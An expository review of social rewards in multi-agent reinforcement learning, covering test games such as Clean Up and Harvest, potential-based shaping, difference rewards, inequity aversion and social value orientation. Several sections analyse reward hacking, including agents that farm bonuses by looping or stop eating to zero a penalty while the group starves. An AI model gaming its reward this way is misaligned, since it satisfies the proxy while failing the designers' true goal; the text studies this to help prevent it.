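# Learning social rewards that transfer across tasks and to other agents

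## What a social reward is and what it means for one to transfer

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a social reward is a term in an agent's training objective that depends on other agents' payoffs, actions or available options. Researchers add such terms because agents that each learn to maximise their own payoff often earn less than they could by cooperating. With the right term, the same agents may share out unpaid work or give a common resource time to recover. But researchers usually tune the term in one game, with one learning algorithm and with agents that all train together. A social reward transfers if it still works when one of these conditions changes.

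### Agents, policies and Markov games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

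The usual model of several agents sharing an environment is a Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. Agents form a team if they all have the same reward function, and are pure rivals if their rewards always sum to zero. Social rewards matter mostly between these extremes, in mixed-motive games, where agents have separate rewards but could still gain by working together.

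Learning is harder here than for a lone agent because each agent's environment includes other agents that are also learning. A policy that used to earn high reward can stop doing so when another agent changes its behaviour. So a designer who tunes a reward by watching one group learn is partly tuning it to that group.

A social dilemma is a situation in which what pays each individual leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. The textbook cases, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are single choices. In a Markov game there is no button for cooperating: an agent has to learn a course of behaviour that may run for hundreds of steps, and a dilemma of this kind is a sequential social dilemma. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give a formal test. Sort the policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Write $C(k)$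 for what an agent earns by cooperating when $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents cooperate, and $D(k)$ for what it earns by defecting. The game is a dilemma if:

- $C(N-1) > D(0)$, so that everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$, so that cooperating with everyone beats cooperating alone;
- $D(k) > C(k)$ when $k$ is small (fear of being exploited), when $k$ is large (greed), or both.

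Nobody can derive these curves analytically for a game with moving players and growing apples, so Hughes and colleagues measured them. They created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to do the unrewarded work, and created restrained harvesters by preventing some agents from picking where apples were sparse. Then they compared the payoffs.

### Three test games

Three games recur in this research. The simplest is Escape Room, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). An agent can stay put, go to a lever or go to a door. An agent that leaves by the door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if enough agents pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a version in which three of the five agents must pull the lever, so the group's highest possible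 total reward is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners get no reward, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents. The original version is harsher because every agent that changed position loses 1 if too few agents pull.

Escape Room fits the formal test a little awkwardly. If all five agents pull the lever, nobody is at the door and each loses 1, which is worse than all five doing nothing. So cooperation has to mean dividing up the roles, and dividing them fairly means taking turns over many episodes.

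In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues built, agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a body of water some distance away. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and past a threshold none grow. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the field to do it. Each episode starts with the waste just past the threshold, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned.

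Unlike Clean Up, which requires work, Commons Harvest requires restraint. Apples are again worth 1 each, but an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the probability that an empty cell refills at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps in a full patch and 200 steps beside a single remaining apple, and a bare patch never recovers. Each agent does best by eating the apples before the others do.

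Games with the same name can differ between papers, so moving a reward from one paper's Harvest to another's already changes the task. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite for testing agents among unfamiliar partners, sets Harvest's three regrowth probabilities at 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001. An apple with only one other apple left nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow, as long as a whole episode in the earlier version. Punishment also differs. Hughes and colleagues let agents fire a beam that takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, while the beam in the Melting Pot version of Clean Up removes its target from play for 50 steps.

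### The general form

Most social rewards fit one pattern. The agent's objective is its own task reward, which the environment gives it for its own events such as eating an apple, plus a social term. Mohamed and colleagues write it as

$$u_i^t = r_i^t + F_i(e_1^t, \dots, e_N^t), \qquad e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t .$$

Here $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s task reward at time $t$ and $F_i$ is the social term. Each $e_j$ is a running total of agent $j$'s rewards in which older rewards fade at a rate set by the discount factor $\gamma$ and a second constant $\lambda$. Hughes and colleagues introduced the running total because agents rarely eat on the same step, so comparing rewards on single steps would show very little about who is doing well.

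Proposals differ in their choice of $F_i$. It can be the average of the others' totals, a penalty on the gaps between totals (inequity aversion), or a mix of the agent's own and others' outcomes, with weights set by an angle (social value orientation). Some social rewards leave payoffs out and depend on what other agents do or could do.

In Escape Room, a social term can make cooperation worthwhile without making it easy for the agents to discover. Suppose the term is $\alpha$ times the average outcome of the other four agents. On the first step, two agents are at the lever, two are at the door, and the fifth is undecided. If the fifth agent pulls the lever, it loses 1, the two at the door gain 10 each and the two at the lever lose 1 each, so the others average 4.5. If it stays put, the others average −0.5. Pulling is therefore worth $5\alpha - 1$ more than staying, which makes it the better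 choice when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. But if nobody else is at the lever, pulling helps no one and the agent loses 1, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Keeping each agent's own reward in the objective preserves information about which agent earned it. If a designer replaced the sum with the group's total, every agent would receive the same number, which, as Du and colleagues explain, does not distinguish the agent whose action earned the reward from an agent that was doing something unhelpful. After training, researchers usually score agents on task rewards alone, without the social term. The most common measure is the collective return, which is the sum of all agents' task rewards, however they are divided.

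### Three claims in one word

To claim that a social reward transfers can mean any of three things.

**Task transfer** means that a reward designed or learned in one task produces the intended behaviour when agents train with it in another. **Learner transfer** means that the reward still works when a different agent, with another body or learning algorithm, trains on it. **Partner transfer** means that an agent trained with the reward still behaves as intended among agents it did not train with. Unlike the other two, partner transfer involves no new training, so it tests the policy the reward has already produced.

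A social reward that works well in one task may help little in another. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a penalty for being ahead of the others, which they compare to guilt. In Clean Up, two of the five took up steady cleaning and the group's return was high, since the fastest way for an agent to shrink its penalty was to clean and let apples grow for everyone else. In Harvest, the same penalty brought only a small improvement. Its size depended on the exact layout of the apples, which changed rapidly, so it was a poor guide to restraint.

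Transfer can also mean keeping Clean Up and changing the learner. The penalty depends on apples eaten, not on which control an agent presses, so an agent with its controls reversed could in principle learn to clean from it just as well. Evidence on changing the algorithm is more mixed. Mohamed and colleagues applied the same formula on their own map with PPO, a different learning algorithm from the one Hughes and colleagues used. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether, and tuning led to a weak penalty instead. At best, then, the formula transferred but its weights had to be retuned.

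Partners also pose a problem for transfer. Agents without the penalty have no individual incentive to clean, and Hughes and colleagues found that groups cooperated only when a large share of their members had it. They describe their agents as "quite exploitable". These results come from mixed groups during training, so they suggest a problem with partner transfer but don't test it directly by placing trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

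Agapiou and colleagues' scenarios directly test transfer to other agents. In one version of Clean Up, four trained agents share the map with three strangers that eat and never clean, so a group that has learned never to clean fails. In another, three trained agents join four strangers that clean constantly and ignore free-riding. The trained agents then help everyone most by eating, and a group that has learned always to clean wastes its effort.

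A reward signal that works only where it was tuned is of little use to designers whose agents will meet unfamiliar ones. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Each manufacturer controls only the training of its own cars. According to Du and colleagues, an agent in this setting must cooperate with partners willing to reciprocate while resisting those that try to exploit it. A high score with training partners is weak evidence of either ability because, as Agapiou and colleagues argue, agents that train together can overfit to one another's behaviour, which can look like progress.

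### Carrying over a reward instead of a policy

An engineer who wants to use old training in a new setting can copy either the policy or the reward. With a copied policy, the agent acts competently from the first step, but the policy was learned for the old controls and surroundings. A copied reward defines only what counts as success, so the agent has to learn again how to achieve it.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, compared the two using single agents. Their system learned a reward function over many training runs in a small grid world with three objects. One object was always bad, one was always good, and the third could be either, with new values in each run. They then used the learned reward to train agents with left swapped for right and up for down, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, a different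 algorithm from the one used when the reward was learned. The reward was useful to all three. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward depending on changes in the agent's situation and not on the actions that caused them.

Two methods that transfer policies did badly when the controls were swapped, and neither could be applied when the set of moves grew or the algorithm changed. When nothing changed, the copied policies performed well from the start, and one of the two methods beat the learned reward.

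These experiments each involved a single agent, and there is reason to expect social rewards to transfer less well. In a room with fixed objects, the behaviour that earns the most reward is the same for every learner. In Clean Up, it depends on what the other agents do, and they are relearning too. The same reward could lead one group to divide the work well and another to leave the river with no one cleaning it.

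### Exploited rewards and rewards that fail to transfer

A social reward is a proxy for an outcome the designer wants, such as a clean river or a fair share of the apples. Reward exploitation, called reward hacking in the wider literature, means earning a high designed reward without producing that outcome. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward function, which leads to poor performance on the true reward function.

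Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle whether the policy an agent ends up with is harmful or fine. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts the result as reward hacking if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than a base policy the designer could have used anyway. For a social reward, a natural base policy is that of the same agents trained on task reward alone.

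That comparison alone cannot distinguish exploitation from failed transfer, because agents that learned nothing useful from the reward could also fall below the base. Telling the two apart also requires checking how much of the designed reward the agents earned, since agents that exploit a reward maximise it through the wrong behaviour, but they may never maximise a reward that fails to transfer.

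The penalty for being ahead has both allowed a bad outcome to satisfy it and given agents too little help in finding a good one. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues' agents stopped eating, which left nobody ahead and brought the penalty to zero, its best possible value, while the group starved. This failure was not purely a fault in the reward, because dividing plenty of apples equally would also have brought the penalty to zero while earning task reward. The agents had satisfied the social term without maximising their whole objective. In Harvest, the penalty gave agents little help in discovering restraint. A clearer signal or more exploration might help when agents fail to maximise a reward, but better learners will only exploit a faulty reward more thoroughly.

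Whether a result counts as exploitation also depends on what the designer wanted. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues' agents gathered 1,530 apples in total with a purely benevolent social term, more than with any other term they tried, but the poorest agent got none. The reward worked if the goal was to gather apples, but a designer who wanted every agent to eat would have to call it exploited.

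## When a reward for cooperation can be guaranteed not to be exploited

Suppose a designer wants two agents to share food, and gives each agent a bonus of 1 for every apple it hands to the other. Eating an apple also gives a reward of 1, but each apple can be eaten only once, so the agents get far more reward by passing a single apple back and forth forever without eating it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one pass per step, each agent's discounted bonuses total about 50.

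A lone agent can also exploit its reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap.

### A bonus that pays nothing for going in circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of bonus that agents cannot farm like this. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in score whenever the state changes:

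$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent learns with. A bonus of this form is potential-based shaping.

In the apple example, the first agent's potential can be 1 when its partner holds the apple and 0 when the first agent holds it. With $\gamma = 1$, the first agent gets a reward of $1 - 0 = 1$ for handing the apple over and $0 - 1 = -1$ for getting it back, so the total reward for the round trip is 0.

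Discounting doesn't reopen the loophole. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, add up the bonuses over a whole run. Each potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the one it loses on leaving, and only the potential of the starting state remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

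The agent cannot change where it starts, so all its policies receive the same total bonus. For a lone agent, the best policy without the bonus is therefore still the best policy with it. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

With several agents there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. The standard substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can earn more by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. This is because shaping subtracts the same number from what an agent earns under each of its policies, so it doesn't change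 which policy earns more.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the multi-agent converse, that for any bonus that is not potential-based there is some game whose equilibrium it changes. Suppose an agent can reach the end of a game directly or by a detour. A bonus that is not potential-based can add more reward along one route than the other, say 2 more for the detour. If the task itself gives 1 for going directly and nothing for the detour, the agent should go directly without the bonus but take the detour with it. Such a bonus may still do no harm in the game the designer has in mind.

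Shaped and unshaped agents have the same optimal policies, so behaviour alone may not reveal which reward produced it, which is a problem for anyone inferring rewards from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this invariance to other changes of reward.

### Why shaping cannot solve a one-shot dilemma

In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

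If the agents play once, the game has a starting state and four possible endings. Lu and colleagues' theorem requires every ending to have a potential of zero. The shaping bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ after all four endings, so defecting still gives a reward 1 higher than cooperating.

A designer could break the rule by giving a potential of 2 to the endings in which an agent has cooperated. With no discounting and a starting potential of zero, an agent would receive 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if the other agent defects. Mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium. But the bonus would be a direct reward for cooperating, like the reward for handing over apples, and the theorem would no longer cover it.

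The same goes for any social reward that makes cooperation an equilibrium where the task rewards did not. In Escape Room, a benevolent term with a large enough weight made it worthwhile to pull the lever at a personal loss. The term could do this only by changing which actions earn the most reward. Such a reward might never be exploited, but the designer needs some other argument or evidence to conclude that.

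### Steering agents towards cooperation that was already possible

This limit matters less when agents meet repeatedly. An agent can base its next move on the last round, so that a partner who defects now gets a lower reward later. Cooperation may then already be an equilibrium that the agents fail to find. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used shaping to help them find it.

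They had agents that remembered only the previous round play the game above repeatedly. First they listed all 16 deterministic strategies such an agent can follow and checked which ones are a best reply to themselves after every possible history. Three passed: always defecting, cooperating until somebody defects, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Pavlov earned by far the most of the three when agents sometimes moved at random to explore. After one accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect for a round and then return to cooperating.

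Babes and colleagues then calculated the value of each state to a Pavlov player and used these values as potentials. Their agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had proved that shaping a Q-learner has the same effect as adding the potentials to its starting estimates, so experience can override the shaping.

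Shaping mainly improved the lower-scoring runs. Over 1,000 runs, a shaped agent paired with an ordinary Q-learner averaged 2.25 per round at the 25th percentile, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped one. The medians were almost identical, at 2.79 and 2.78. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped results as consistent cooperation, but this somewhat overstates the 25th-percentile result, since full cooperation yields 3 per round.

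The shaped agent still exploited a partner that always cooperated. It averaged 3.97 against that partner, which means that it defected almost every time. The theorem predicts this, since the agent's goals were still those of the task. A designer who wanted to prevent such exploitation would need a different reward. An agent that always cooperates can itself be exploited, and averaged only about 0.1 against a Q-learner. Babes and colleagues point out that carelessly added bonuses for cooperation can produce agents that always cooperate.

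The method also depends on the task and the learner. Against a Pavlov player, an agent that defects gets 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumes. At Babes and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, those two rounds are worth 4.9, compared with 5.7 for cooperating in both. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 4 to 5, defection is worth 5.9 and Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. Agents then need to remember two rounds to sustain cooperation, and the designer needs new potentials. The learning rate also matters, because if the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner before the partner can adapt to it.

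Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect of bad potentials. In their two-agent game, the first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, after which both agents pick an action. The reward is then 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match is not, because the first agent would do better to play safe.

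Unshaped Q-learners ended up matching 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured the mismatch lowered it to zero, but those agents settled on the safe option instead of learning to mismatch. Agents learned to mismatch only when Devlin and Kudenko switched to a bonus that was not potential-based, which gave 10 for taking the risk and 30 for reaching the mismatch. With that bonus, a mismatch earned a total of $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe.

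Bad shaping did little harm to these agents because the equilibrium they fell back on had a payoff of 9 instead of 10. In a social dilemma, agents may fall back on an equilibrium in which nobody cleans the river. The theorem restricts the agents to outcomes that were already equilibria, and some of those may be terrible.

Good potentials are also hard to find. According to Lu and colleagues, a good choice is the value of each state at equilibrium, but calculating it requires a full model of the game. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, cite the difficulty of designing potentials as a reason not to use them. They had a language model write reward programs for agents that cook together in the video game Overcooked, trained new agents on each program, and kept the programs whose agents earned the most task reward. This screens out programs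 whose agents hoard ingredients instead of delivering meals in the kitchen and with the learning algorithm used for the test, but it proves nothing about other kitchens or learning algorithms.

### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

If the designer can say what the group should achieve, there is a way to change the incentives and still keep a guarantee. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, start from a "world utility", a single score for the behaviour of the whole system. They then look for private rewards that will lead learning agents to raise it. The difference reward comes from this line of work. It pays an agent the group's outcome minus what that outcome would have been had the agent done some fixed default action:

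$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $G$ is the group's score, $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what the others did, and $c_i$ is the default.

Suppose four agents share a dirty river. Each agent that cleans adds 8 apples, which all four share equally, and incurs a private penalty of 3. A cleaner gets back only 2 of its 8 apples, so cleaning changes its payoff by $2 - 3 = -1$. This is true however many others clean, so selfish agents all leave the river dirty and get nothing. If all four cleaned, each would get $8 - 3 = 5$.

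Now let $G$ be the sum of the four payoffs and let the default be not cleaning. Each cleaner raises $G$ by $8 - 3 = 5$. The difference reward is 5 for cleaning and 0 for not cleaning, so all four agents clean.

The second term in the formula does not depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent raises its difference reward by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, $G$ rises by the same amount, so the agent cannot earn more by making the group worse off. The choice of default doesn't affect this. If the default were cleaning, the agent would get 0 for cleaning and −5 for not cleaning, and the gap would still be 5.

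Giving every agent the full group score would create the same incentive, but in the river example each agent's reward would vary by up to 15 depending on the other three agents' choices, and the difference reward removes that noise.

Difference rewards don't remove the need to coordinate. In Escape Room, an agent that pulls the lever alone gets a difference reward of −1, so everyone doing nothing is still an equilibrium, even though every agent now shares the group's interests.

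The guarantee also depends on being able to calculate both terms. The designer needs a known group objective, and a total is suitable only if it is acceptable for some agents to end up with much less than others. The designer also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Some rewards for influencing other agents also use a counterfactual, but they measure the change in the others' behaviour. In a simulator, the designer can calculate the counterfactual by rerunning the episode with that agent's action changed. Devlin and Kudenko object that, outside a simulator, methods of this kind need the reward function or every agent's actions, which agents built by different people may not disclose.

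In a long task, the counterfactual has to cover the whole episode. In Clean Up, for example, cleaning produces no apples on the step when it happens. If the designer compares only the apples eaten on that step with what the group would have eaten had the agent stood still, an agent that cleans gets 0 and an agent that eats an apple gets 1. This is the same as the selfish reward that the difference reward was meant to replace. Covering the whole episode avoids this problem, but the designer then has to predict how the apples, and perhaps the other agents, would have responded over hundreds of steps.

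Wolpert and Tumer assume that the designer sets every agent's reward. If only one of the four agents at the river has the difference reward, it cleans alone, losing 1 while each of the others gains 2. The group's total rises by 5, as intended, but selfish partners can easily exploit the agent.

### Why most other rewards can go wrong

Both constructions are safe because, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping ranks an agent's policies exactly as its task reward does, and a difference reward for the whole episode ranks them exactly as the group's score does. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward such as a simple bonus for cleaning usually cannot rank policies a little differently from the true objective without ranking some of them in a harmful way.

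In their definition, two reward functions are hackable with respect to a set of policies if the set contains some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward does not.

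The theorem concerns a single agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. Then any two rewards that are unhackable on the set must rank all its policies identically, unless one is trivial and gives every policy the same value.

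The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward therefore defines one direction of improvement in the space of frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, and the frequencies can shift slightly in any direction the policy's choices allow, some small shift increases the return under one reward and decreases it under the other.

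In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. The proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable: whenever one choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy, its true reward is at least as high. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

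The theorem still applies if the set includes only policies within some fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not apply to finite sets, such as the set of all fully deterministic policies. In a finite set, if at least two policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But designers cannot usually count on this exception, because many learning algorithms, including the PPO used in several social reward experiments, adjust action probabilities continuously.

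The theorem applies fairly directly to social rewards when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If its whole training objective, task reward plus social term, ranks any of its policies differently from the designer's objective, then some change of policy improves the training objective but not the designer's. Nearly every social reward in use is hackable in this sense. When the other agents are learning too, the theorem does not describe how the group will develop.

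Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and this applies to social rewards too. Their definition, which they call "arguably too strict", counts a proxy as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny and no learner would ever come across it. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rises with the proxy early in training and then collapses, so a designer who stops checking after a good start can miss the collapse.

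The looser standard in *Correlated Proxies* is easier to meet because the result only has to do as well as a base policy. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that the rewards its method produces are not hackable under it. In a social dilemma, though, the standard may be too easy to meet. If the base policy is that of a group of selfish agents beside the river, the group earns nothing, so a social reward that got one agent in four to clean would meet the standard with a total of 5, even though the group could have earned 20.

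## Fixed social preferences and the games they are tuned to

No general theorem provides guarantees for a social reward that makes cooperation worthwhile where it was not before, so designers have mostly relied on experiment. They take a preference that psychologists or economists use to describe people, write it into the agents' rewards, and adjust its weight until the agents cooperate. The weight needed depends on the game's payoffs, the units of reward, the number of players and the learning algorithm.

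### Counting a partner's reward

The simplest such preference adds a partner's reward to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define it for two agents as

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j .$$

An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 0.5$ counts both rewards equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid higher values because these can leave the pair worse off. For example, an agent with $\alpha = 0.75$ would give up a reward of 3 for its partner to gain 2.

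They proposed this reward for the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is already an equilibrium but a risky one. Two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. In their simulations, hunting together gave each agent 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the partner did, and hunting alone gave a lower payoff that they varied. If that payoff is −4, a selfish agent should hunt only when it expects its partner to hunt with probability at least 5/6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 5/12 is enough, because an agent that forages while its partner hunts now has the partner's loss included in its own reward.

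Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's $\alpha$ widens the range of starting beliefs from which both agents learn to hunt. In simulation, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. So a designer who controls only one agent may increase that agent's own payoff by giving it a prosocial reward, if its partner is also learning.

The benefit varied a lot between games. When four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, where the group's success depended on whoever put in the least effort, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents. One prosocial agent also helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt. In that version, the stag chased the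 nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random usually met it alone and learned to keep away.

### The weight a Prisoner's Dilemma requires

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the social reward has to create an equilibrium that selfish agents don't have. The calculation is simpler if the agent maximises $R_i + aR_j$, which leads to the same choices as the formula above when $a = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3a$ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good when $a \geq 2/3$. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5a$ and defecting is worth $1 + a$, so cooperating is at least as good when $a \geq 1/4$. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning best whatever the partner does, only if $a$ is at least 2/3.

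If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the first condition becomes $3 + 3a \geq 5.5$, and the threshold rises to about 0.83. An agent with $a = 0.7$ gets 5.1 from cooperating with a cooperator in either game. It therefore cooperates with a cooperator in the first game, where defecting is worth 5, but defects in the second, where defecting is worth 5.5. It would still cooperate with a defector in the second game, because cooperating is worth 3.85 and defecting is worth 1.7. Two such agents therefore have an equilibrium in the second game in which one always cooperates and the other always defects.

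Changing the units of reward can cause the same problem without changing the game. Suppose the second agent's designer doubles all its payoffs, to 10, 6, 2 and 0. If that agent were selfish, its best choices would stay the same. But the first agent now compares $3 + 6a$ with 5, so its threshold against a cooperator falls to 1/3. The second compares $6 + 3a$ with 10, so its threshold rises to 4/3. With $a = 0.7$ for both, the first agent always cooperates and the second defects against it. A fixed weight therefore has a consistent meaning only if one unit of reward is worth the same to every agent.

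### Penalising gaps between agents

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a preference in 1999 that depends on differences between payoffs. As Hughes and colleagues give it, an agent among $N$ players has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i .$$

Here $B_i$ adds up how far the agent is behind each agent that has more, $A_i$ adds up how far it is ahead of each agent that has less, and both sums are divided by $N-1$. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty for being behind to envy and the penalty for being ahead to guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ in most people.

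In the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets $5 - 5\beta$, so guilt makes it cooperate when $\beta$ is at least 0.4. When the lone defector's payoff rises to 5.5, the threshold becomes about 0.45. Neither penalty makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, because the agent would get a lower payoff and also end up with less than its partner. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and inequity aversion turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt.

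For games that unfold over time, Hughes and colleagues calculated both penalties from fading running totals of each agent's reward, so an agent can be penalized many times for the same apple. Their best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If the totals fade by 5% per step, an apple that puts an agent further ahead of everyone adds penalties of 0.05, then 0.0475, and so on, for an undiscounted total of 1, which equals the reward for the apple. If the totals fade by 10% per step, the penalties add up to only 0.5. Changing the rate of fading therefore also changes the strength of the preference.

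In the 2018 experiments, guilt helped most in Clean Up, while envy helped most in Harvest. One envious agent out of five was enough to sustain the apples in Harvest, because it used the punishment beam to fine agents that overharvested. But the group lost much of its reward to the fines. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, since fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the successes partly to timing. Both penalties arrive soon after the selfish act, whereas the damage to the apple supply builds up slowly. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They call the formula's success "task-conditional", since it works where the behaviour that closes a gap between agents also happens to be the behaviour the group needs.

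Agents can also reduce envy by destroying what others have. In a two-agent test, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uneaten apples. Envious agents learned to press it, though it gained them no apples.

### Aiming for a share

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target. They first describe the division of rewards by an angle,

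$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. If an agent has 2 apples and the others average 6, the angle is about 72°. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent with nothing among others that have something observes 90°. The agent then maximises

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert \theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta \rvert ,$$

where $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is its target angle and $w$ is the weight of the penalty for missing it.

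The angle depends on the ratio of rewards, so doubling everyone's rewards leaves it unchanged, but the penalty weight still depends on their scale. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a target of 45° that defects against a cooperator gains 2 but misses its target by 45°. To prevent defection, the penalty must be at least 2/45, or about 0.044, per degree. If all payoffs double, the gain from defecting becomes 4, so the weight has to double too.

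McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. Their two games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and each patch dies when its last apple is gone. They chose $w$ separately for each game by trying several values in populations where every agent had a target of 90°. The best value was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up.

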